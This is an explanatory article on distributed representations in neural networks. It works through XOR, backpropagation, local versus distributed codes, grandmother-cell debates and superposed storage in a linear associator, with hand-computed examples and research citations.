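# Distributed representations in neural networks, and whether learned codes are random or designed

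## Units, activations, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many small computing elements called units. Large language models and the programs that predict the shapes of proteins are neural networks. In a distributed representation, each thing the network represents corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. In a local code, each thing has its own unit. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for distributed codes in the 1980s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count that work among the beginnings of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A piece of a network's knowledge is much easier to find, check or change if it is stored in one place.

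### A network small enough to compute by hand

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the adjustable strength of that connection), and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The result is the unit's activation.

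Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a network with two inputs, one output and a "hidden" layer of two units in between. It computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. All four weights into the hidden layer are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, and the output unit has weights 1 and −2 and no bias. Written out:

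h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

Suppose both inputs are 1. Then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as it should be. The other cases work the same way.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Hidden activations (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The activations of a layer form a vector, and each unit corresponds to one axis of the space that vector lies in. With two hidden units, the vector is a point in a plane. With thousands, it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, which Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the representation space.

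The network needs a hidden layer because a single unit of the kind in use in 1969 cannot compute exclusive or, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that year. Such a unit can only draw a straight line through the plane of inputs and answer 1 on one side of it. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0), which need the answer 1, from (0, 0) and (1, 1), which need the answer 0. The hidden layer maps both inputs that need the answer 1 to the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the points for the other two inputs.

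The activation of hidden unit h₁ is the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ is active only when both are on. Neither unit alone represents the property the network is meant to detect, that exactly one input is on. That property appears only in the combination h₁ − 2h₂.

### Activations pass, weights stay

Each new input replaces the hidden activations in the table, but the six weights and two biases are the same in every row. So saying that a network "represents" something can mean either that its current activations carry the information, or that its weights let it produce the right answer whenever it is given the right input.

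An early experiment shows the difference. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Each fact was a triple of a person, a relationship, and a second person who has that relationship to the first. To ask who Colin's aunts were, they switched on the input units for Colin and "has aunt", and the output units for his two aunts became active. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, the network also got the remaining four right.

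While Colin's unit is on, the activations in later layers carry information about Colin. Most of the other facts exist at that moment only as connection strengths, and the same strengths have to encode all of them. Rumelhart and colleagues say the network "knows" a triple, meaning only that it can produce the third term from the first two.

### How training sets the weights

Jurafsky and Martin set the weights of the exclusive-or network by hand. Larger networks get their weights from an algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent. The algorithm needs examples and a measure of error, called the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between the actual and desired output, summed over output units and examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

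The gradient consists of one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss,

Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

where E is the loss and ε the step size. Take the exclusive-or network, but suppose the output unit's second weight starts at −1 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 where it should be 0, and the loss is ½. The gradient for each output weight is the error (1) times the activation arriving on that connection, so 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. With ε = 0.1, and with the rest of the network left alone, the weights move from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1. The output falls to 0.5 and the loss to 0.125.

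But the same step made the network slightly worse on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the output fell from exactly 1 to 0.8. One weight affects the output for several inputs, so training goes through the examples repeatedly to find values that work tolerably well for all of them.

The gradient takes more work to compute for weights further from the output, because changing them affects the loss only through the later layers. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues described, finds it with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time.

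The examples specify only inputs and desired outputs, so nothing in the task fixes what a hidden unit should respond to. The weight changes determine when hidden units should be active, which, as the procedure's inventors put it, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

### Where chance comes in

Gradient descent cannot start with all weights equal. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same activation and get the same gradient, so they stay identical throughout training. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore started from small random weights "to break symmetry", and programmers still do.

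In one of their experiments, the network had to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. The starting weights lay between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the network had learned a solution with two hidden units. Within each unit, the weights at mirrored positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancels to zero and both units stay off. Any other row turns one of them on, and that unit suppresses the output. The sizes of the weights on each side of the middle are close to 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of about 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-rows produces a different total. Swapping the two hidden units along with their connections would not change what the network computes.

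The order of the training data is another source of chance, because training programs usually shuffle the data. Large networks are trained by updating the weights after each small batch of examples, so each update depends on the batches that came before it. Order made no difference in that experiment, because the experimenters added up the gradient over all the examples before changing the weights.

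A random-number generator sets a network's starting weights and shuffles its training data. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, so reusing a seed reproduces the same starting weights and data order, while a new seed changes both. *PolyPythias* (2025) uses the term this way in its release of 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Experimenters can also use separate seeds for the weights and the data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did this in a study of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. On its smaller datasets, some combinations of seeds worked well, and others did little better than a model that always gives the most common answer.

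Repeating a large training run with new seeds takes a lot of compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports its main results from one run per configuration, because its experiments on models with three billion weights alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It repeats only the most important configuration, for a total of three seeds. Evidence from many seeds therefore tends to come from small models.

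The weights don't change after training ends. If a program then randomly samples a model's next word, it reintroduces chance only into the output.

### Transformers, as far as necessary

Most language models today are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of the textbook, describe the vector as passing up through the layers in a stream, with each component taking its input from the stream and adding its output back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention components bring in information from other positions in the text, which is needed to determine, for example, whether "it" refers to a chicken or a road. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately.

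An MLP layer is much like the hand-computed network above, but wider. It takes in a vector, passes it through one hidden layer, and outputs a vector. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 coordinates and the hidden layer had 2,048 units. Researchers commonly call these hidden units the neurons of a language model, although *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation vector.

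An MLP neuron reads from the stream by taking a weighted sum of all its coordinates and applying a non-linear function, which gives one number, the neuron's activation *a*. (In the gated variant used by newer models such as Llama 3, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through the non-linear function.) The neuron writes to the stream by multiplying its outgoing weights, one for each coordinate, by *a* and adding the result to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats this product as the neuron's individual contribution. A single neuron can therefore change every coordinate. Because the stream is a sum, a later layer receives only the total and not the separate contributions of each component.

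### Features, probes and ablations

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space. In the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take as their starting point, an activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

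h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

In a stream with only two coordinates, French might have the direction (1, 1) and dogs the direction (1, −1). A French sentence without a dog then gives (1, 1), an English sentence about a dog gives (1, −1), and a French sentence about a dog gives (2, 0). The first coordinate is positive in all three cases, so by itself it is little help in identifying the features. But half the sum of the two coordinates recovers "French" exactly, and half their difference recovers "dog". A feature with a neuron to itself is the special case in which the feature's direction runs along one of the axes.

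Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the concept and causally affect what the model does with that concept. They caution that even if adjusting a direction makes a model refuse more or fewer requests, that direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

Researchers test the predictive half with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network itself is left unchanged. They collect activation vectors for many inputs, label each input by whether it has the property, and fit the probe to predict the labels. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability between 0 and 1. On the exclusive-or network, a linear probe for "exactly one input is on" cannot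 classify all the raw inputs correctly, but it can do so using the hidden layer's activations.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, if the exclusive-or network had a third hidden unit that copied x₁ and had an outgoing weight of zero, a probe would read x₁ off the hidden layer without error, even though that unit would have no influence on the output. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and require an intervention for claims near the top.

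Ablation is the simplest intervention. It means switching a part off, typically by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what changes. Without h₂, the four outputs of the exclusive-or network become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the output for both inputs on is wrong. Without h₁, the output is 0 for every input. Removing the idle third unit changes nothing. In large networks the results are harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one (the "hydra effect"), which can make a part look less important than it was.

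### Two questions about a trained network

A trained network could store each fact or property in its own unit or a few weights of its own, or it could store several in the same units and weights. If several are stored together, the question is how to read one without interference from the others.

Whether anyone or anything planned that spread is a separate question. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The little network that detects symmetry is a reason to be careful about concluding that such mechanisms are random. Its weights began as random numbers and nobody chose the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, but the ratio has a definite function in detecting symmetry.

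## Local and distributed codes

A network's code assigns a pattern of activation to each entity the network represents. The code determines how easily a later layer can read one entity from the activations, and how much the others interfere. Most later writers start from the definitions in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local code uses one unit for each entity, while a distributed code represents each entity as a pattern over shared units. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain or network to have separate modules for, say, mental images and sentence structures, with units shared only among the items inside one module.

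### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared several codes for coloured shapes. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah reuses the example in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023). With four colours (red, green, blue and black) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), there are 16 possible objects. Each unit is either on or off.

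A local code for 16 objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, needs 16 units, one per object. A layer can also represent them with eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a red circle turns on "red" and "circle". Thorpe called this code semi-local. Four units are enough if each object gets an arbitrary pattern, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. A red circle might be 0011 and a blue square 0101. One object has to get 0000, which looks the same as no object.

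The smaller codes save units but cannot always distinguish one set of objects from another. Suppose two objects appear together, and a unit is on if either object turns it on. The local code can represent any set of objects. In the eight-unit code, a red circle and a blue square turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", but so do a blue circle and a red square. The representation doesn't specify which colour goes with which shape, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem. Of the 120 possible pairs of objects, the 72 that differ in both colour and shape are all ambiguous in this way.

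The four-unit code does even worse, because every pair of objects looks like a single object. For example, 0011 and 0101 together give 0111, which is the pattern for a third object. This kind of failure, in which two patterns active together form a blend that could have come from other patterns, is usually called the superposition catastrophe, a term that goes back to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986.

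The codes also differ in what a single unit in the next layer can pick out. Such a unit adds up the weights from the active units and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it should turn on for black circles and red triangles, but not for black triangles or red circles. With the local code, two positive weights are enough. With the eight-unit code, this is the exclusive-or problem again, and no set of weights can solve it. The weights for "black" and "circle" would together have to exceed the threshold, and so would those for "red" and "triangle", so the four weights would have to total more than twice the threshold. But the weights for "black" and "triangle" must total no more than the threshold, and so must those for "red" and "circle", so the same four weights can total at most twice the threshold.

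There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of the 16 objects, counting the empty set. The last column of the table shows how many of these sets one further unit can pick out.

| Code | Units | Unambiguous pairs (of 120) | Sets one further unit can pick out (of 65,536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | 120 | 65,536 |
| One unit per colour and per shape | 8 | 48 | 6,902 |
| Arbitrary on-off patterns | 4 | 0 | 1,882 |

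The local code is better on both counts, but it generalises poorly. Suppose a network learns to turn an output on for red circles, red squares and red triangles, and to leave it off for the same shapes in other colours. It is then shown a red star for the first time. In the eight-unit code, training has strengthened the connection from the "red" unit, so the star turns the output on too. In the local code, the unit for red stars was never active during training, so gradient descent has left its outgoing weight at the starting value. In the four-unit code, some of the learning carries over to the red star, but what carries over depends on which patterns happen to overlap.

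The local code also shows a weakness of linear probes. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on it by adding up the units for the four red objects, but Olah thinks it would still be wrong to say that this code has a feature for red.

Hinton and colleagues counted automatic generalisation among the main virtues of distributed codes. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas is similar, the network's predictions about gorillas change as well. The same effect between unrelated items is harmful and is called interference. To get this generalisation in a local code, the designer has to add a mechanism, such as a connection through which the chimpanzee unit partly activates the gorilla unit.

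Local codes also have trouble with new concepts, because each new concept needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues imagined a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others. The chance that at least one of them is connected to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. In a distributed code, a new concept only needs a new pattern over the existing units.

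### How many things a layer can represent

A layer of *n* on-off units has *n* possible patterns if exactly one unit is on at a time. If exactly *k* are on, it has *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!), the number of ways to choose *k* units out of *n*. If any combination can occur, it has 2ⁿ. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100 patterns with one unit on, 75,287,520 with five on, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ without restriction.

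A code is sparse if each item turns on a small fraction of the units, and dense if it turns on a large fraction. Dense codes convey more information per unit. By the standard formula for information, which Hinton and colleagues cite, an on-off unit conveys 1 bit on average if it is on half the time, but only about 0.29 bits if it is on 5% of the time.

These capacities hold for one item at a time. When two five-unit patterns with no unit in common are active together, they turn on ten units, which contain 252 different five-unit patterns. If all 75 million patterns stood for items, the blend could be split into two items in 126 ways. If the network uses only 10,000 of those patterns, scattered at random, the chance that any of the other 250 patterns in the blend stands for an item is only about 3%. A sparse code can therefore mostly avoid the superposition catastrophe if it leaves the great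 majority of its patterns unused.

### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues showed that a layer can represent continuous properties such as position more precisely when its individual units respond less precisely.

A layer can represent the position of a single dot in a square with a local code, which divides the square into small zones that don't overlap and gives each zone its own unit. With 100 units in a 10-by-10 grid, a dot that moves straight across the square produces only ten different patterns. Accuracy, measured by the number of patterns along such a path, grows with the square root of the number of units, and in a space of *k* dimensions only with the *k*-th root.

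In a coarse code, each unit has a large circular zone that overlaps with many others. A dot turns on every unit whose zone contains it, so the active units together confine the dot to the small area where all their zones overlap. As the dot moves, the pattern changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone. A straight path passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius *r* of it, and it crosses the edge of each zone twice. The number of distinct patterns along the path is therefore proportional to both the number of units and the radius:

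a ∝ n · r

For example, if 100 zones of radius 0.2 are scattered at random over a square of side 1, about 40 centres will lie within 0.2 of a path through the middle. The pattern therefore changes up to about 80 times along the path, compared with ten patterns for the grid. In *k* dimensions the formula becomes a ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹. It takes six numbers to specify the position, orientation and end point of an edge in three-dimensional space, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

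Coarse coding cannot separate several dots that fall into the same zone, so Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the usual distance between dots that are present together. Nearby dots also turn on nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effects on the next layer. Coarse coding therefore suits tasks in which the right response to a dot is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours.

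The idea also works for things that have no position. A unit can stand for a set of items, and the active units together represent the item that belongs to all of their sets. The choice of sets matters. Hinton and colleagues consider a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Units for single letters cannot separate the words from the non-words, for the same reason that no single unit can compute exclusive or. Units for the letter pairs "wi" and "le" can, so the code does not need a unit for each whole word.

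### What "distributed" means

Researchers used the word "distributed" for several different properties, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what they had in common. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter on his 1991 analysis, one common meaning was that each item takes up many units. Such a code survives damage well because no item depends on any single unit. But a local code with ten identical copies of every unit would also meet this definition, although each unit still stands for only one thing. So would mental images, as traditional psychology describes them.

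Coarse coding was another candidate, but it narrows down an item through overlapping sets, as a Venn diagram does. Older theories of reasoning that have nothing to do with neural networks also use such diagrams.

Van Gelder himself defined distribution as superposition, in which the same resources represent several different things at once. He had already called this the essence of distribution in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989). The definition covers both patterns over the same units and associations in the same weights. He acknowledged that superposition comes in degrees, since two items may share all of their units or only a few. According to LibreTexts, the definition still does not set neural networks apart, because older models that describe concepts by lists of features also reuse the same features for many concepts. Van Gelder later became less certain, and allowed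 in his encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources at all.

Whichever definition is used, a code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things it represents. Thorpe's eight-unit code has one unit for each colour and each shape, so it is local for colours and shapes. It is distributed for coloured shapes, because a red circle turns on two units, each of which is also used for other objects. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, make the same point about a well-known model of reading. Its middle layer has a unit for each letter in each position, so it is local for letters but distributed for words.

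Stewart et al., who build networks of simulated spiking neurons, conclude that calling neurons local or distributed makes no sense without specifying the stimuli. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" to "moving", since both need a frame of reference. According to the slides, each neuron on its own must be a local code for something, even if that thing has no name.

### Composition and superposition

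Thorpe presented his codes as steps on a scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that they differ in two ways that a single scale cannot capture. The eight-unit code uses composition, representing an object by combining the codes of its independent properties. The four-unit code uses superposition, representing more things than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, use "superposition" in the same way, to mean that one neuron helps represent several features, so that the population can represent more features than it has neurons. This sense is narrower than van Gelder's, which covers any sharing of resources, and differs from the superposition catastrophe, which concerns patterns active at the same moment.

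Composition and superposition both use a layer's limited set of patterns, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A layer of *m* on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ patterns to distinguish the combinations, so *n* cannot be larger than *m*. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ features, although reading them out then requires a non-linear step.

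Thorpe's codes fit this account. The eight-unit code has 256 patterns, enough for every combination of its eight features to have its own, and single objects use only 16 of them. The four-unit code uses all 16 of its patterns for the 16 single objects, so it has none left for combinations.

Codes with the same number of units can use different strategies. Suppose the four-unit code reserves two units for colour and two for shape. It still represents 16 objects with four units, but now one further unit can pick out any single colour or shape. Colours and shapes compose with each other. The four colours can share two units because no object has two colours, so the layer needs no pattern for "red and green".

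Thorpe also described a code of this mixed type, which he called semi-distributed. In Olah's description, two units together represent green and two others represent square. The same kind of saving is possible when features can occur together but rarely do. Networks can use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which is the subject of a later section.

Much of this distinction is already implicit in the 1986 chapter, and Olah does not claim that it is new. Composition lets knowledge about chimpanzees carry over to gorillas, because the two patterns share the part that stands for apes. Coarse coding gets its accuracy from overlapping patterns, and the chapter warns against crowded dots because those patterns stop working when too many things are present at once. Olah adds that one code cannot have both advantages to the full, so people who credit distributed representations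 in general with good generalisation and huge capacity are combining the merits of different codes.

A network with a compositional code is easier to understand than one that gives every object an arbitrary pattern. If objects have 20 properties, each with ten possible values, a researcher has to learn about 200 features in the compositional code but 10²⁰ separate cases in the arbitrary one.

### Grandmother cells

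Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated the same alternatives for brains. A "grandmother cell" would respond specifically to one's grandmother. The idea comes from a hypothetical scenario that Jerry Lettvin of MIT proposed in the late 1960s, according to Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*. Few people defended the pure form of this view, in which each concept has its own neuron. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both that view and the opposite extreme, in which every concept involves all the neurons, and argued for a compact code closer to one neuron per concept.

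Page (2000) complained in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* that psychologists had come to underestimate localist models. He called a model of word recognition localist if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds most strongly to that word. The unit may also respond weakly to similar words, a word may have several such units, and other parts of the model may use distributed codes.

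Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, replied that the modeller should not decide in advance whether a code is local or distributed. They recalled that early researchers often wired networks by hand and, when they did, tended to give each unit a meaning. A network that learns can develop whatever code suits its task. They expected dense, overlapping codes where similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud, and much sparser ones where similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in naming faces.

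They also had evidence that learning does not reliably give individual units a meaning. In some training runs of Hinton's network for two family trees, single hidden units stood for nationality, generation or branch of the family. More often, these properties corresponded to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Each of these directions combines several units.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from human patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. They first showed each patient between 71 and 114 pictures of famous people, places and other things. Of the 993 neurons recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, as New Scientist reported in *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'* (2005).

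One patient had a neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. According to a press release from the University of California, Los Angeles, *Single-Cell Recognition* (2005), a neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a caricature of her, pictures of her as Catwoman and her written name. A neuron in a third patient responded to the Sydney Opera House and the words "Sydney Opera", but also to the Baha'i Temple.

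The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that findings like these support localist theories. He granted that a neuron may respond to more than one thing, but held that what matters is whether it *codes for* more than one. In a localist model of reading, for example, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", but that unit codes only for "blue".

In their 2010 reply, Plaut and McClelland point out that showing a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. Quian Quiroga and others had estimated in 2008 that each familiar item activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about two million of the billion neurons there. They concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

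A rough calculation shows how such a neuron can still look like a grandmother cell. Suppose every neuron responds to one in 500 of the things a person can recognise. In a test with pictures of 100 things, about 18% of neurons will respond to at least one picture, not far from the 13% in the actual screening. About nine in ten of those will respond to exactly one. So we should expect highly selective responses in a test of this size even if every neuron helps represent many things.

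Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli that a neuron is estimated to respond to might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the estimate is based on the proportion of distinct stimuli that a neuron responds to. If a neuron responded to only one distinct stimulus, and that were at least 0.2% of the total, there could be at most 500 distinct stimuli, which is far too few.

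Evidence for distributed codes can also be misleading. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys. They found that the number of faces that can be told apart from the activity of N neurons grows exponentially, roughly as 3 × 2^(0.4N). From this they inferred that the code must be distributed. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, accepts the measurement but argues that a localist code can produce the same result. In his example, a cell that responds most strongly to his great-aunt would also respond quite strongly to his grandmother, who looked similar, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell therefore carries information about faces it does not stand for, and recording from more such cells adds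 more of that information. Page simulated a localist network on 110 faces and found the same pattern as in the monkey recordings.

Both sides can explain most of the recordings. Plaut and McClelland's more basic objection is that localists have never specified what counts as one thing. They ask about the piece of toast that Bowers may have had for breakfast on February 28, 2009. He had never seen it before, so he can hardly have had a neuron for it. A neuron for toast in general would miss distinctions between pieces of toast that sometimes matter. If each past piece has its own neuron, and these neurons together recognise the new piece, then many units represent it and the code is no longer local. A localist can answer that Page's definition covers only familiar things of a type that the modeller has named. But then whether a code counts as local depends largely on the choice of type, and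 the claim that a brain uses a local code has no content until someone has made that choice.

### Networks that hold several words at once

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and try every input, but for a long time few did. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, attribute this to psychologists' firm belief in distributed codes. When Bowers and others examined single units, they found that whether a network learns selective units depends on its task.

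*Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014) reports a first test of the idea that short-term memory favors selective codes, because it has to hold several things at once and distributed patterns then blend. A recurrent network, one whose hidden units also receive their own earlier activations as input, learned to hold several words at once over the same units. It developed units for single letters and single words, and it had more of these units when it had to hold more words.

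Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, then asked whether such a code can also handle new words. Every word combined one of ten opening letters, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had 30 input units for these letters, 200 hidden units and 30 output units. It had to reproduce lists of one to nine words in order. One version learned from a vocabulary of 30 words and another from 300. Training continued until each could recall half of its six-word lists, which took 3 million trials for the small vocabulary and 15 million for the large one. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the same words one at a time.

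A hidden unit's selectivity score for a letter is its lowest activation for any word with that letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. A score of 1 means the unit is fully on for every word with that letter and off for all others.

| Training | Vocabulary | Success on new words | Hidden units with selectivity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
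| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as on familiar words | 14 |

Bowers and colleagues attribute the poor result for the small vocabulary to a bias toward familiar words. With only 30 words, the network can resolve an ambiguous blend by settling on the most likely combination of familiar words. This works for lists of known words but gives wrong answers for new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit each blend for the bias to help, and training produces letter units instead. The comparison in the table supports this account, because the network did well on new words with the same 30-word vocabulary when it did not have to hold several words at once.

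The researchers repeated the simulations five times, and selective units appeared only in the networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary, which had 12.4 on average. The researchers also reran three networks from earlier studies. The one that had failed on new items had no units above 0.5, while the two that had succeeded had 18 and 12. Difficulty alone did not produce selective units. Training on words one at a time with only ten hidden units took 10 million trials and produced none.

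The team switched off 33 units of varying selectivity, one at a time, and found that the network did not always depend on even its highly selective units. Removing a unit that was active for a certain letter made the network fail on 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. This damage was far more specific than in a simulation that Hinton and colleagues had run with a distributed code, where losing one unit slightly raised the error rate for several words. But the network still recalled every word with an "i" after losing its most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for that letter. Removing another "i" unit, which scored only 0.42, made it fail on every word with an "i". The network could do without its only selective unit for "x" too, so it must also have represented "x" in some more distributed way.

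These networks were not sparse either. A word activated about 14% of the hidden units in the network with letter units and about 20% in the corresponding network without them. A network can be selective without being sparse, or the reverse, because selectivity concerns how many things a unit responds to, while sparseness concerns how many units respond to a thing.

The selective units in the 2015 experiment are compatible with distributed representation because they represented letters, and the code for words was still distributed. In Olah's terms, it resembles Thorpe's eight-unit code, which represents objects as combinations of properties, with one unit for each property. Composition is also the natural explanation for the success with new words. Letter units alone would not have been enough for the task, because "ban, dot" and "bon, dat" contain the same letters. Something else in the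 hidden layer had to encode which letters belonged together.

Plaut and McClelland had denied that their approach requires dense codes in which single units have no clear meaning. Their approach lets learning determine the code, and in these experiments training produced units for letters. However, the experiments refute a stronger belief, which Bowers and colleagues describe as common, that networks trained in this way generalise only through distributed codes.

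Short-term memory may not require selective units. Bowers and colleagues cite models that can recall lists with distributed codes because they never have two items active together. Some store the list in temporary changes to the weights. In principle, a network could also alternate rapidly between patterns. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition*, argues that standard feed-forward networks cannot hold several concepts active at once, but that networks built to resemble the brain more closely can. Transformers partly avoid the problem because they keep a separate vector for each token, so two words in a text need not share one.

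## How one set of weights stores many associations

A pattern of activation lasts only as long as the input that produced it. A network stores whatever it keeps from one input to the next in its weights, and most networks use the same weights for everything they have learned. Keeping many associations in one set of weights is called superposed storage. The simplest network that does this is the linear associator, which has no hidden layer and no non-linear function, so a reader can work out every number by hand.

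### The linear associator

A linear associator stores pairs. Each pair consists of a cue, which is a pattern over the input units, and an answer, which is a pattern over the output units. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson were among the researchers who described such memories in 1972. To store a pair, multiply every number in the answer by every number in the cue, and add each product to the weight that connects those two units. The grid of products is the outer product of the answer and the cue, and the weight matrix W is the sum of these grids:

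W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the cue and answer of pair 1, and ᵀ means the cue is written as a row. For a single weight, this rule goes back to the neurophysiologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the change in a weight as the product of the two activations and a learning rate.

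Recall multiplies the matrix by a cue *a*, so each output unit adds up its inputs times their weights. The result is

Wa = b₁(a₁·a) + b₂(a₂·a) + …

where a₁·a is the dot product, found by multiplying the two cues number by number and adding up. The output is therefore a mixture of all the stored answers, and each answer counts in proportion to the overlap between its own cue and the present one. Two cues are orthogonal if their dot product is zero.

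This example uses four input units, two output units and two pairs of cues and answers. Pair 1 has the cue (½, ½, ½, ½) and the answer (2, 4). Pair 2 has the cue (½, ½, −½, −½) and the answer (6, −2). Each cue has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the two cues are orthogonal.

| Weights | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | From input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1: pair 1 contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
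| To output 1: pair 2 contributes | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| **To output 1: total** | **4** | **4** | **−2** | **−2** |
| To output 2: pair 1 contributes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| To output 2: pair 2 contributes | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **To output 2: total** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

The network stores only the totals. Cue 1 gives ½(4 + 4 − 2 − 2) = 2 for output 1 and ½(1 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 4 for output 2, which is exactly the answer in pair 1. Cue 2 gives ½(4 + 4 + 2 + 2) = 6 for output 1 and ½(1 + 1 − 3 − 3) = −2 for output 2, which is exactly the answer in pair 2.

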